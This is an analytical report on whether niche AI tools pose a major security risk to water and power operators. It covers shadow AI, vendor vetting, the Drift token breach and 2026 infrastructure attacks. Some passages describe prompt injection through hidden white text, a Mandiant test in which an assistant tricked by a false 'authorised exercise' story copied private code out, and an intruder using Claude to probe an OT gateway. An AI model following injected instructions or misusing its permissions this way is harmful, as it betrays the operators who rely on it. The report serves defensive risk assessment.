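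Fast adoption evidently doesn't make a product safe. But Censys could only rank products it recognised, so its finding doesn't show how Langflow compares with a tool that has no signature. Langflow's long CVE record is also partly due to the attention it has received, just as a little-known tool may have a short record because few people have examined it. The four exploited flaws are harder to dismiss on those grounds, because attackers have used them against Langflow's owners.

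A flaw in a popular product also hurts more organisations at once. TrendAI's popularity study gives the example of a server with 80,000 stars, where even a moderate number of issues would have a large effect. A government worried about many hospitals failing on the same day should therefore pay close attention to popular software. A single hospital has more reason to care about the chance that its own tools will let an intruder in than about how many others are affected. Using a tool with very few customers may offer it some protection from criminals who attack whatever they find.

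That protection is probably getting weaker. Oliveira and Fiser used AI agents to search 19,000 code repositories, most of which no human researcher would have had time to read. The agents were wrong far more often than they were right, but an attacker can rule out many false alarms by testing them. Criminals could search obscure open-source tools the same way. Hosted services are less exposed because their code isn't public, though an attacker can still probe them from outside. Customers of a niche tool may also depend entirely on the vendor to notice an attack and tell them, whereas customers of a popular product tend to hear about it and get a fix.

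### Judging the second premise

The evidence does not establish that niche AI tools have more flaws than well-known ones. It is plausible, given what small vendors can afford, but the one large study of popularity found no difference and was too imprecise to rule one out. The data for a better test may already exist. eSecurity Planet reported that Black Kite found critical unpatched flaws at roughly 6,200 AI companies, or 34.2% of those it examined. Comparing that rate between small and large companies would be a start, although large companies run more servers, which gives flaws more places to occur. A stronger test would be to pay the same team to attack, with permission, 50 obscure hosted services and 50 well-known ones chosen at random.

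The weaker claim, that nobody knows how many flaws niche tools have, is well supported. Hardly anyone tests them, the CVE catalogue can't make up for the lack of testing, and hosted services often have no public record of flaws at all. But this ignorance extends well beyond niche tools. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, noted that MCP's security risks had received little systematic study, even though thousands of servers were already available and popular AI applications supported the protocol. Chat & Ask AI had an enormous audience, but its database was open until Harry examined it. It is more useful to know whether anyone independent has tested a product recently than how famous it is.

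With the second premise weakened in this way, the argument depends more on the third. A tool that nobody has examined is a hazard mainly to a buyer who can't, or doesn't, get it examined, whereas reading the contract carefully won't protect a buyer from a tool known to be full of security holes.

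## Why security vetting can miss small AI vendors

Security staff can vet only the tools they know about, and AI tools often arrive without their knowledge. An engineer signs up for a free trial and pastes in a report. A supplier adds an AI feature to software the operator approved years ago, as Google did with the model in Chrome. A contractor inspects a pumping station, feeds the notes to an AI service it chose itself, and sends back a PDF. The contractor's service is the hardest to spot because the data is sent from the contractor's computers and doesn't appear in the operator's network logs.

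### Shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without their organisation's approval or knowledge. The engineer's free trial is the standard example. The Chrome update and the contractor's service fit the definition less well because no employee chose them, but they also bypass vetting.

One prominent figure for shadow AI is misleading. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, gives the share of employees using unapproved AI as 45% in its opening summary, triple the year before. Lower down, it gives 45% as the share who frequently use AI tools of any kind. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the study itself, which counts regular users "(authorized or not)". Even that number depends on what "regular"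 means. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that only 18% of employees used AI weekly and 30% monthly, based on data from LayerX, a security company Akamai recently bought.

Counts of personal account use, which the employer doesn't manage, come closer to measuring unvetted use. Verizon found that 67% of users reached AI services from non-corporate accounts on company devices. The cloud security company Netskope put the share at 47%, including people who also used their employer's approved tools, according to ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) reported that Netskope's data ran from October 2024 to October 2025. Akamai also found 47%, but it counted conversations, not people. Of the remaining conversations, which took place under company identities, 14.4% ran on personal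 subscriptions, so about 55% of all conversations took place outside a company licence.

Employees who use personal ChatGPT accounts bypass their employer's controls, but not necessarily by choosing an obscure vendor. The best measurement of niche tool use is Akamai's ranking of AI applications by popularity within organisations. On average, more than 20% of staff used each of the top four. The share fell below 5% after the tenth application and was close to zero by the thirtieth. Akamai describes the rest as a "long tail" of niche, regional and personal choices that the security team often cannot see. In Netskope's *An AI Reality Check*, the average enterprise used 60 AI apps each week, up from 35 a year earlier. If both patterns hold at an operator with 400 employees, it probably has dozens of AI apps with only a handful of users each.

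These figures cover the outgoing connections that internet scans miss, so they support TrendAI's first premise better than its own scan does. But they come from two companies that sell monitoring products, and they cover those companies' own customers. Neither company reports infrastructure operators separately, and monitoring software on a work laptop can't record what an engineer does on a personal phone.

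Security expertise offers limited protection. Akamai cites news reports from early 2026 that a US official accidentally put internal CISA documents into a public AI service. CISA is the agency that advises infrastructure operators on cybersecurity.

### Pressure to approve

Even when a tool is vetted, reviewers may feel pressure to approve it. Trend Micro's press release *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (25 March 2026) describes a global TrendAI survey of 3,700 business and IT decision makers, 67% of whom said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said that competition and internal demand had overridden them. It isn't clear whether that is one in seven of all respondents (about 530 people) or of those who felt pressured (about 350).

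If the 3,700 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error for the 67% figure would be only a point or two. How TrendAI chose the respondents matters more, and its release doesn't name the polling firm or give the survey dates. The results for single countries are less reliable. Daily Tribune's *Firms rush AI rollout despite security risks* (2026) reports that the survey included 200 people in the Philippines, where 67% of IT leaders and 72% of business leaders felt pressed. If each group had 100 people, the margin of error for each would be about nine points, so the five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

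A manager who felt pressed to approve a tool but turned it down could also truthfully answer yes. TrendAI's release doesn't show how many projects went ahead, how many of the tools came from small vendors, or how infrastructure operators compared with everyone else.

TrendAI also has a commercial interest in this finding, because a manager who is worried about AI and unable to stop it is close to its ideal customer. The survey's other results fit that description: 57% said AI was advancing faster than they could secure it, only 38% had comprehensive AI policies, and 31% lacked the means to observe or audit AI agents. This doesn't discredit the 67% figure, since pressure to adopt AI is plausible.

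### Seven checks on one small vendor

Vetting usually involves some version of seven steps: an inventory of tools, a vendor questionnaire, an independent audit, a scan for flaws, an outside security rating, a contract and later reviews. A hypothetical example helps show what can go wrong at each step.

A water utility has 250 employees, two of whom look after security alongside other work. Its maintenance manager wants a $400-a-month tool from a six-person company. Engineers upload pump maintenance logs, and the tool returns a weekly summary of which pumps need attention. The vendor runs the tool on a rented cloud server and sends the text of the logs to a much larger AI company's language model.

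The utility's inventory depends on purchase records, sign-in records, network logs and honest answers from staff. A small vendor leaves little trace in any of these. A free trial produces no invoice, and a monitoring product may file an unknown AI site under general business software, just as internet scanners lack signatures for obscure products. In this case, an engineer has been uploading logs to the free version for five weeks. The security staff find out only because the free version isn't good enough and the manager asks for $400 a month for the paid one.

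The utility then sends the vendor a spreadsheet of 180 questions. It needs written answers, ideally with supporting policies and records. The vendor has no head of security, so it enters the founder's name. When asked whether different people write the software and release it to customers, it admits that its two developers do both. A less honest vendor would claim to meet every requirement and look safer. The form dates from 2019 and has a question about encryption, which the vendor can truthfully answer yes, but none about language models, so the utility doesn't learn from the answers that the vendor sends the utility's logs to a second company.

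The utility then asks for a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but covering the accuracy of the system's processing is optional. The company describes the system to be examined and can leave out its suppliers' controls, including those of the model provider.

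A six-person vendor that opened four months ago may have no SOC 2 report. The examination can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the company has only a short record for an auditor to test. It may send its cloud provider's report instead, which is good evidence about the data centre but doesn't cover whether one of the vendor's customers can read another's logs.

The utility can't scan the tool for flaws because the software runs on the vendor's server. The CVE catalogue of known flaws is unlikely to help with a small hosted service. With the vendor's written permission, the utility could hire a tester to open two accounts and try to get from one into the other. Automated scanners mostly look for outdated components and common mistakes, so they can easily miss an error in the vendor's own code that allows this. The vendor agrees to a test, but the cheapest quote is $8,000, and the tool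 costs $4,800 a year.

Outside security ratings don't require the vendor's cooperation. A rating company grades a vendor on what it exposes to the internet, such as unpatched servers and expired certificates. Coverage can be broad, as in the Black Kite study that eSecurity Planet reported on. But our vendor has only one website and one rented server, both up to date, so it gets a good grade based on very little evidence. A rating of Codeway's visible servers might well have missed the misconfigured database behind its leak.

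A contract is useful if the vendor can keep its promises and pay damages when it breaks them. The utility asks for notice of any breach within 48 hours, deletion of its data on request, a ban on using the logs to train models, and notice before the vendor changes models. The vendor, keen to win its first water company, agrees to everything. However, its own contract with the model provider limits what it can deliver. If that provider keeps all inputs for 30 days, the vendor cannot have them deleted within a week. The utility also negotiates $1 million of liability for a leak, but the vendor has $60,000 in the bank and no insurance.

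For later reviews, the utility plans to ask the vendor once a year what has changed. In the fourth month, the vendor switches to a cheaper model and forgets to tell the utility. In the seventh, it adds a feature that drafts work orders. In the ninth, a competitor buys the company. When the annual review begins, the utility's file includes none of these changes.

### What AI adds

Most of these difficulties have little to do with AI. If the same six people sold software that charted pump logs, the utility would still face the free trial, missing audit, unaffordable test and worthless liability clause.

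The change of model is more specific to AI. Vendors of ordinary hosted software also change it without warning, but a new language model can change what the tool leaves out while the screen looks the same. Suppose the old model's summaries always included repeated complaints about vibration, and the new model's summaries sometimes omit them. The tool would pass every security check, because nobody has broken in and no data has leaked, but an engineer relying on the summary might miss a failing pump.

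The utility can guard against this by keeping a set of old logs with known answers and running them through the tool every month. The size of the set matters. If the new model drops an important warning from 2% of logs, independently each time, the chance that a test catches at least one is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of logs that contain such a warning

With 50 logs the chance is about 64%, and with 150 it is about 95%. Someone has to assemble those logs and judge the summaries, but the vendor doesn't have to cooperate.

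Reliance on an unseen model provider is a more familiar problem. Small software companies have long depended on cloud hosts and payment processors, and EU data protection law already restricts how a vendor passes personal data to further suppliers. Pump logs contain little personal data, so those rules do little to help the utility. With AI, however, the hidden supplier performs the product's main function and processes everything the customer sends. The vendor may also switch providers as prices change. The utility could deal with much of this by adding a question to the form that asks for the name of every company that receives the text.

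Hidden instructions are harder to handle because a language model receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. An attack that exploits this confusion is called prompt injection. In the utility's case, a contractor's report might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to describe pump 7 as healthy. An engineer wouldn't see it, but the model might follow it. Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers can reliably prevent by keeping commands and data apart, but language models have no equally reliable remedy.

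*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, still finds that prompt injection is a main route of attack in companies' AI systems. In one test, Mandiant's staff falsely told an internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and it copied private code to an account they controlled. They gave the assistant this story directly instead of hiding it in a document, but the test shows that a model can misuse permissions it legitimately holds. A SOC 2 report or an outside rating is unlikely to reveal that weakness.

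TrendAI has a point when it claims, in Geller's account, that vetting tools and processes weren't designed for obscure AI services. But the claim combines two problems that can occur separately. A niche AI tool can change models or follow hidden instructions, as a famous chatbot can, and it may also lack an audit, as a small payroll company may. A large AI company is more likely to have an auditor's report and staff who announce changes, which makes the AI-specific problems easier to track.

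How often vetting fails is still unknown. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, up 60% from about 30% the year before. Evidently many supplier problems get past existing checks. The figure doesn't show how many of those suppliers were small or sold AI, or how many of the victims had vetted them.

### Standards and laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing two guides that could help, but neither is finished. One adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. A preliminary version, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. Participants at its January workshop on the draft raised doubts about, among other things, how stable the guidance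 would remain. NIST held more working sessions in April and May. By mid-November, it was still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page. It had also renamed the project, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence", though the page describes much the same scope.

The other guide is specifically for critical infrastructure. In a concept note of 7 April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley proposed a profile for trustworthy AI that covers both office systems and OT. It is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and then, according to NIST, state their requirements to developers and supply chains in a form they can act on. That would suit the water utility, whose 2019 questionnaire doesn't cover models. NIST (2026) also released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems in November, with comments open until 18 December.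 It could give buyers and vendors a shared vocabulary, but it isn't a vetting procedure.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, already offers STAR for AI, an extension of its public registry of cloud providers' security practices. A vendor can enter by completing a standard questionnaire about its own AI controls, and a higher level requires independent certification. A six-person vendor can afford the entry level, but that level relies on the vendor's word, just as the utility's spreadsheet does. Its main advantage is that the vendor can answer one set of AI-specific questions and show the answers to every customer.

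CIP-013, a mandatory standard for the North American power grid, requires grid companies to have a written plan for assessing supplier risk when they buy certain important systems. The plan must cover how suppliers report incidents and known flaws, how the company verifies that software is genuine, and how it controls suppliers' remote access. The EU's broader NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and drinking water to manage security risks from their direct suppliers, taking account of each supplier's weaknesses and development practices.

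| Standard or law | Status | Whom it binds | Whether it reaches a six-person hosted AI vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST cybersecurity profile | Preliminary draft, under revision | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Only if a customer chooses to apply it |
| NIST critical infrastructure profile | Concept note, April 2026 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Only through customers' requirements |
| STAR for AI | Available | Vendors that choose to take part | Only if the vendor applies |
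| CIP-013 | In force | Grid companies with higher-impact systems | Indirectly, if its product is part of such a system |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Indirectly, through customers the law covers |

CIP-013 wouldn't apply to the water utility. Even at a power company, it probably wouldn't cover the log summariser, because the grid standards focus on systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and this tool only produces a weekly summary. Other grid standards could apply if the logs held sensitive system information. CIP-013 also doesn't cover contract terms or the supplier's performance, so a company can comply without getting the promises it asked for.

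If the utility were in the EU, NIS2 would apply to it, since its 250 employees would put it well above the usual threshold of 50. The vendor would generally be too small for the law to bind it directly. The utility would have to consider the vendor's security, with some freedom in how to do so. This duty covers direct suppliers, but the model provider is a supplier's supplier. The directive's preamble suggests that organisations could consider such companies too, but does not require it.

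None of the five exempts AI. The NIST draft supplements existing frameworks, which suggests that NIST thinks their design can be extended. The larger gap is that these rules can help only after an operator knows about a tool and decides that it matters.

### The cost of strict vetting

An operator could refuse every vendor without a SOC 2 report, a recent security test and ample insurance. That would exclude some careless companies, but also careful ones that can't afford to meet these requirements. Suppose the six-person vendor has 60 customers each paying $4,800 a year, or $288,000. A $30,000 audit would take about a tenth of its revenue. If every customer also sent a questionnaire that took six hours to complete, answering them all would take one employee nine working weeks.

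The buyer's time is limited too. At 12 hours per tool, reviewing the 60 AI apps in Netskope's average enterprise would take one person 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work. The water utility is smaller and may have fewer apps, but nobody there works on security full time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure and found that differences in resources between operators greatly affected how well they could manage the risks. One participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior managers passed to one another.

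Slow or strict vetting can also drive staff back to shadow AI. TrendAI's March release claims that this often happens when security teams have to react to decisions from above, though it gives no figure. Providing approved tools may reduce the problem. Netskope's data showed a decline in reliance on personal accounts, as ITPro noted, and one plausible reason is that more employers now provide such tools. If an operator refuses the log summariser without offering an alternative, its engineers may paste the same logs into a riskier tool.

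A sensible compromise is to match the checks to what the tool handles. A program that rewrites press releases hardly needs an $8,000 test, while one that stores the locations and faults of every pump might. Operators can also share the work, and CSET's report mentions vetting products as one form of mutual assistance between them. If ten water utilities split the bill for the test evenly, each would pay $800, and the vendor would have one set of findings to fix. The vendor would have to tell the utilities when it changed its model, and they would need to agree on who repeats the test.

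## What a compromised AI tool could do to an operator

TrendAI's fourth premise is that an attacker who compromised a niche AI tool could seriously harm the operator using it. The extent of the harm depends mostly on what the tool can access.

A tool can have access at four levels: the data staff give it, the accounts it can use, the office systems it can change, and operational technology (OT). More things usually have to go wrong at each successive level, so the operator has more chances to stop an attacker.

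### From uploaded data to OT

At the first level, the tool holds only what people have typed or uploaded. An attacker can get this data by breaching the vendor alone, which the operator can't prevent once the data has been sent. The operator can only reduce the exposure by sending less, removing names and locations first, and getting the vendor to delete old files. Some of the data stays useful to an attacker for a long time, because an operator may keep the same pumping station for 30 years. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists network diagrams, equipment inventories and schematics among the records to protect first.

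The second level depends on access tokens, digital keys that let one service act in another on a user's behalf without a password. Suppose an engineer wants an AI assistant to summarise her email. She clicks "connect", logs in to the email service and approves a list of permissions. The email service then gives the vendor a token, which the vendor stores and sends with each request. A thief who copies the token can make the same requests without her password or the code on her phone, because she has already logged in.

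Narrow permissions limit the loss, since a token for one mail folder exposes only that folder. Short-lived access tokens also help, but many services issue a refresh token too, which the vendor can exchange for new access tokens for weeks or months. A thief who can use the refresh token can do the same, even if each access token expires after an hour. Some services can also restrict a token to the vendor's known internet addresses, which makes a stolen copy much less useful elsewhere.

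At the third level, the tool can change things as well as read them. An attacker could close work orders for faulty pumps, send invoices from a real employee's address or delete records. This can succeed only if the vendor's security fails, the operator has allowed the tool to make changes, and nobody notices in time. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve anything that is hard to reverse. That works well for five requests a day but badly for 300, because reviewers soon start approving requests without reading them.

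An attack on OT normally needs several more failures to succeed. The attacker has to get from the office network, or from the vendor's own connection, into the network that runs the equipment, and then get a controller to accept a command. Safety devices have to fail to stop the command's effects, and staff have to miss them or be unable to take over by hand. Many operators put firewalls between the office and OT networks, and some send data out of OT over one-way links. A tool that predicts pump failures can work on exported data with no route to the pumps.

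Network separation and firewalls don't stop bad advice, though, such as an altered summary that describes a failing pump as healthy. This method is slow and unreliable for the attacker, who needs somebody to believe the advice. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

The theft of tokens from Drift in 2025 is a well-documented case of harm at the second level. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests.

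Mandiant investigated the breach and found, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, that an intruder had used Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 to download code and add a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud account and took the tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' other services. The security company SpecterOps pointed out in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that Salesloft had kept deployment secrets on GitHub, so control of the GitHub account led to control of the cloud account. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

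The thief used the tokens to copy large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched the data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign, that the main aim was to collect more credentials.

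Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, published a timeline of its own data theft. The thief logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days working out how much data there was and how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare pieced the events together from other logs. Customers had sometimes pasted keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 Cloudflare tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The thief did not get into Cloudflare's own services or infrastructure.

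Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Because that figure counts possible rather than confirmed victims and isn't broken down by industry, it doesn't show how many infrastructure operators lost data.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days after the thief had copied Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare learned of the problem only on 23 August. Salesloft initially believed the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September with new credentials and tighter permissions. Salesloft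 could cancel the tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected other services with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves. A customer with no list of its connections would have struggled to do so quickly.

Sophos (2025), a security company, also used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Sophos and Cloudflare were exposed to the same weakness at the vendor, and they differed mainly in how much access they had given Drift.

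Drift was not a niche tool. Salesloft's site now lists Siemens, IBM and 3M among its customers and advertises annual outside audits, annual penetration tests and cyber insurance. Salesloft may not have had all of these in early 2025, but a company of this kind would probably have passed most buyers' checks. The thief also didn't need to attack the AI in Drift, since an ordinary chat window with the same tokens would have been just as useful. The breach is strong evidence that a supplier's tool can give a thief access to its customers' data, but it doesn't show that little-known suppliers are riskier.

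### Operating knowledge held in AI tools

Some AI tools hold knowledge of how an organisation runs. *AI Skills as an Emerging Attack Surface in Critical Sectors*, a study by Kropotov, Yarochkin and Gelfand that TrendAI published in February 2026, examines the risk this creates. It looks at skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference material that an AI agent uses to do a particular job. A water company's skill might set out which chlorine readings are normal, when to call a supervisor and which alarms are usually false.

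A thief would value such a file because it gathers in one place what an outsider would otherwise have to work out. Someone who knows that an alarm sounds at a reading of 4 can try to keep the reading at 3.9. An attacker who can edit the file could raise the threshold so that the alarm never sounds. Kropotov and colleagues found a cryptocurrency trading skill on GitHub that revealed the thresholds at which its safety controls would stop trading. They also found public skills containing clinical decision logic, materials science parameters and procedures for responding to cyberattacks.

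These examples came from a public collection of skills built by its users. Kropotov and colleagues did not report any theft of skills from an infrastructure operator, so the study shows that skills can hold sensitive knowledge, but not that operators are losing it. They also wrote that one or two stolen skills give an attacker a tactical advantage and that more than 20 allow "strategic modeling" of the organisation, but they gave no data to support the number 20.

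In August 2026, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a conventional supplier to the water sector, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said the stolen material included system designs and configurations for particular customers. He warned that attackers could use an AI model to write attack programs for that equipment from these documents. If he is right, even a leak at the first level could make a later attack on OT easier. An AI vendor that stores the same kind of documents would pose the same risk.

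### The 2026 attacks on water and power

The headline of Geller's article called niche AI tools a "major" risk. One way to test that claim is to compare these tools with the routes attackers used against infrastructure in 2026.

Many of the attacks targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run equipment by following a stored program. On 7 April, the US Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting OT at American water systems and had disrupted some of it (EPA, 2026). The July update to that advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), extended the warning from Rockwell controllers to Schneider Electric and Siemens ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that hackers had altered the stored programs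 so that equipment could become unsafe while operators' displays looked normal.

A further wave of attacks began on 27 July. The FBI and the EPA reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states (FBI, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). The attackers reached controllers that were directly connected to the internet and changed their addresses and passwords. Staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. The effects included lost water pressure and flooding. CISA (2026) also reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

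CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The usual target was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA added that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. Some people had to boil their water, but the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that officials had no evidence of harm to the safety of drinking water.

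Less is known about the attacks on power facilities. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* cites a report in The Telegraph that a break-in by Iran-backed hackers led a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider electricity supply. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. Malware that destroys data hit more than 30 renewable energy sites in Poland, according to Trend Micro's *脅威にさらされる産業インフラ*, TrendAI's August report on threats to infrastructure.

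It is also unclear who carried out some attacks. In a July press release, TrendAI blamed attackers aligned with Iran for tampering with fuel-tank gauges, but TechInformed reports that US agencies had not attributed the tampering to anyone when they warned of it in June.

None of these accounts mentions an AI vendor as the way in. At the water utilities, attackers didn't need one because they could reach the controllers directly. The suppliers mentioned in the agencies' warnings are those who set up the equipment. The FBI noted that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims, which could let an attacker repeat one success elsewhere. CISA warned that utilities might have no record of some modems installed by vendors and contractors, which is the same basic problem that shadow AI poses.

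No source cited here reports a confirmed case of physical disruption through an AI tool an operator had bought, whether niche or well known. The British case doesn't settle the question because it is unknown how the attackers got in. A leak from an AI vendor could also have helped someone plan an attack without the victim finding out. Still, on this evidence, controllers exposed to the internet are a far bigger cause of physical disruption than niche AI tools. The word "major" is easier to defend for data theft, although the best example, Drift, was widely used.

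### Attackers who use AI

Some attacks on utilities have involved AI, but the attackers were the ones using it. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

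The unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and do most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data. Claude wrote one 17,000-line script. After breaking into the utility's office network in January, the intruder had Claude survey it. Claude identified one server as a gateway to industrial equipment, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT. Claude then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder got into the OT.

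The utility had a narrow escape, because the gateway was reachable from the office network and only one password protected it. But the case doesn't support TrendAI's warning about niche tools, because the intruder chose the AI models. Banning every AI product from the utility's offices would not have prevented the attack.

Dragos concluded that AI models sped up known techniques but gave attackers no new abilities specific to OT. Dragos sells the kind of industrial network monitoring it recommends, but this conclusion plays down the danger. The conclusion may already be dated. In August, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers. The agencies described this activity as "reconnaissance and capability development" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*), which falls short of a confirmed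 disruption. Axios linked the scripts to the type of device at the centre of the water attacks. But as of its July alert, the FBI had seen that wave hit only Rockwell controllers, so the attackers may not have used the Siemens scripts there.

### A rough estimate of the risk

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how often a compromised AI tool would lead an attacker to OT, but invented ones can show how the levels combine. Suppose an operator uses 30 AI tools, each with a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is:

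1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Suppose also that 5% of compromises let the attacker into the operator's other systems, and that 2% of those intrusions reach OT. Multiplying 26% by 5% and by 2% gives about 0.026% a year, or roughly once in 3,800 years. Allowing for more than one compromise in a year raises the figure to 0.03%.

On these numbers, the operator should expect to lose some data every few years, but an attack is much less likely to reach its pumps. The result depends heavily on the barriers. If all three percentages were three times as high, the chance of reaching OT would be about 0.8% a year, or about once in 125 years.

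An attacker who compromised a tool with a direct connection to the controllers could skip both later steps, so the risk from that tool alone could approach the full 1%, more than 30 times the risk from the other tools combined. An operator with little time for security should therefore look first for any AI tool that can send commands to OT, even if the vendor is well known.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because many AI tools send their text to the same few model providers. Consider an extreme case in which all 30 tools rely on one provider, and the only danger is a 1% chance that an attacker compromises that provider and, through it, every tool:

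| Event in one year | Independent risks | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| At least one tool compromised | 26% | 1% |
| Ten or more tools compromised | Practically zero | 1% |
| An attacker reaches OT | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Sharing a provider hardly changes a single operator's chance of an attack on its OT, but it matters to a government because bad years become less likely and much worse. If 10,000 such operators faced independent risks, attackers would reach OT at about three of them a year. If they all relied on one provider, a century would typically have 99 quiet years and one year in which attackers reached OT at about 300 operators.

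In practice, dependence is less complete than this. A model provider receives the text customers send but may not hold the tokens a vendor stores, so a breach of the provider would be more likely to expose data than to give access to accounts. In the Drift case, the shared weak point was the vendor, which held tokens for hundreds of customers.

### What CISA and TrendAI advise

The guidance from CISA and its partners, which include agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is voluntary and has four principles:

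1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether a task in OT needs AI at all, or whether an established method would do.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and testing before use.
4. Build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely.

To separate AI tools from machinery, the agencies prefer designs in which the operational technology network sends data out to the AI system without giving it a lasting connection back in. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also say that if the AI fails, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual control.

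They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, which could weaken manual operation as the last barrier. The FBI found that the harm from July's attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. Few organisations in the SANS survey could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours.

The guidance includes a fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists for this system is that the operator might replace equipment too early. A missed warning would usually be worse, because the generator could fail unexpectedly. An attacker able to alter the system's output would have good reason to suppress its warnings.

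The agencies advise operators to demand a list of the software components in a product, to ask where its AI models are hosted, and to require the vendor to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should also ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection and whether they can switch off its AI features. The agencies ask for the same openness from obscure and well-known vendors, which is sensible given that Drift was a popular product. A small vendor could answer most of these questions without paying for an audit.

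TrendAI set different priorities in its August report, a month before the warning about niche tools. Trend Micro lists eight recommendations, with these three at the top:

- Build a complete inventory of OT equipment before attackers do.
- Make virtual patching, which blocks attacks on a known flaw without changing the vulnerable software, a permanent process.
- Prioritise rapid containment of intrusions alongside detection.

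The other five recommendations cover regulation, AI-based detection for OT, attacks that exploit people, rules on where data may be kept, and sharing intelligence with governments. None of the eight covers vetting AI suppliers. Following the recommendation on detection would even mean buying another AI product, and TrendAI ends the report by matching features of its own Vision One to the capabilities it says operators need.

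The omission doesn't contradict the September warning, since the August report is mainly about attackers who use AI. But an operator that could afford only three security projects and followed TrendAI's August ranking would spend nothing on checking its AI vendors. It would still gain some protection against a compromised tool, because rapid containment limits the damage however an intruder gets in.
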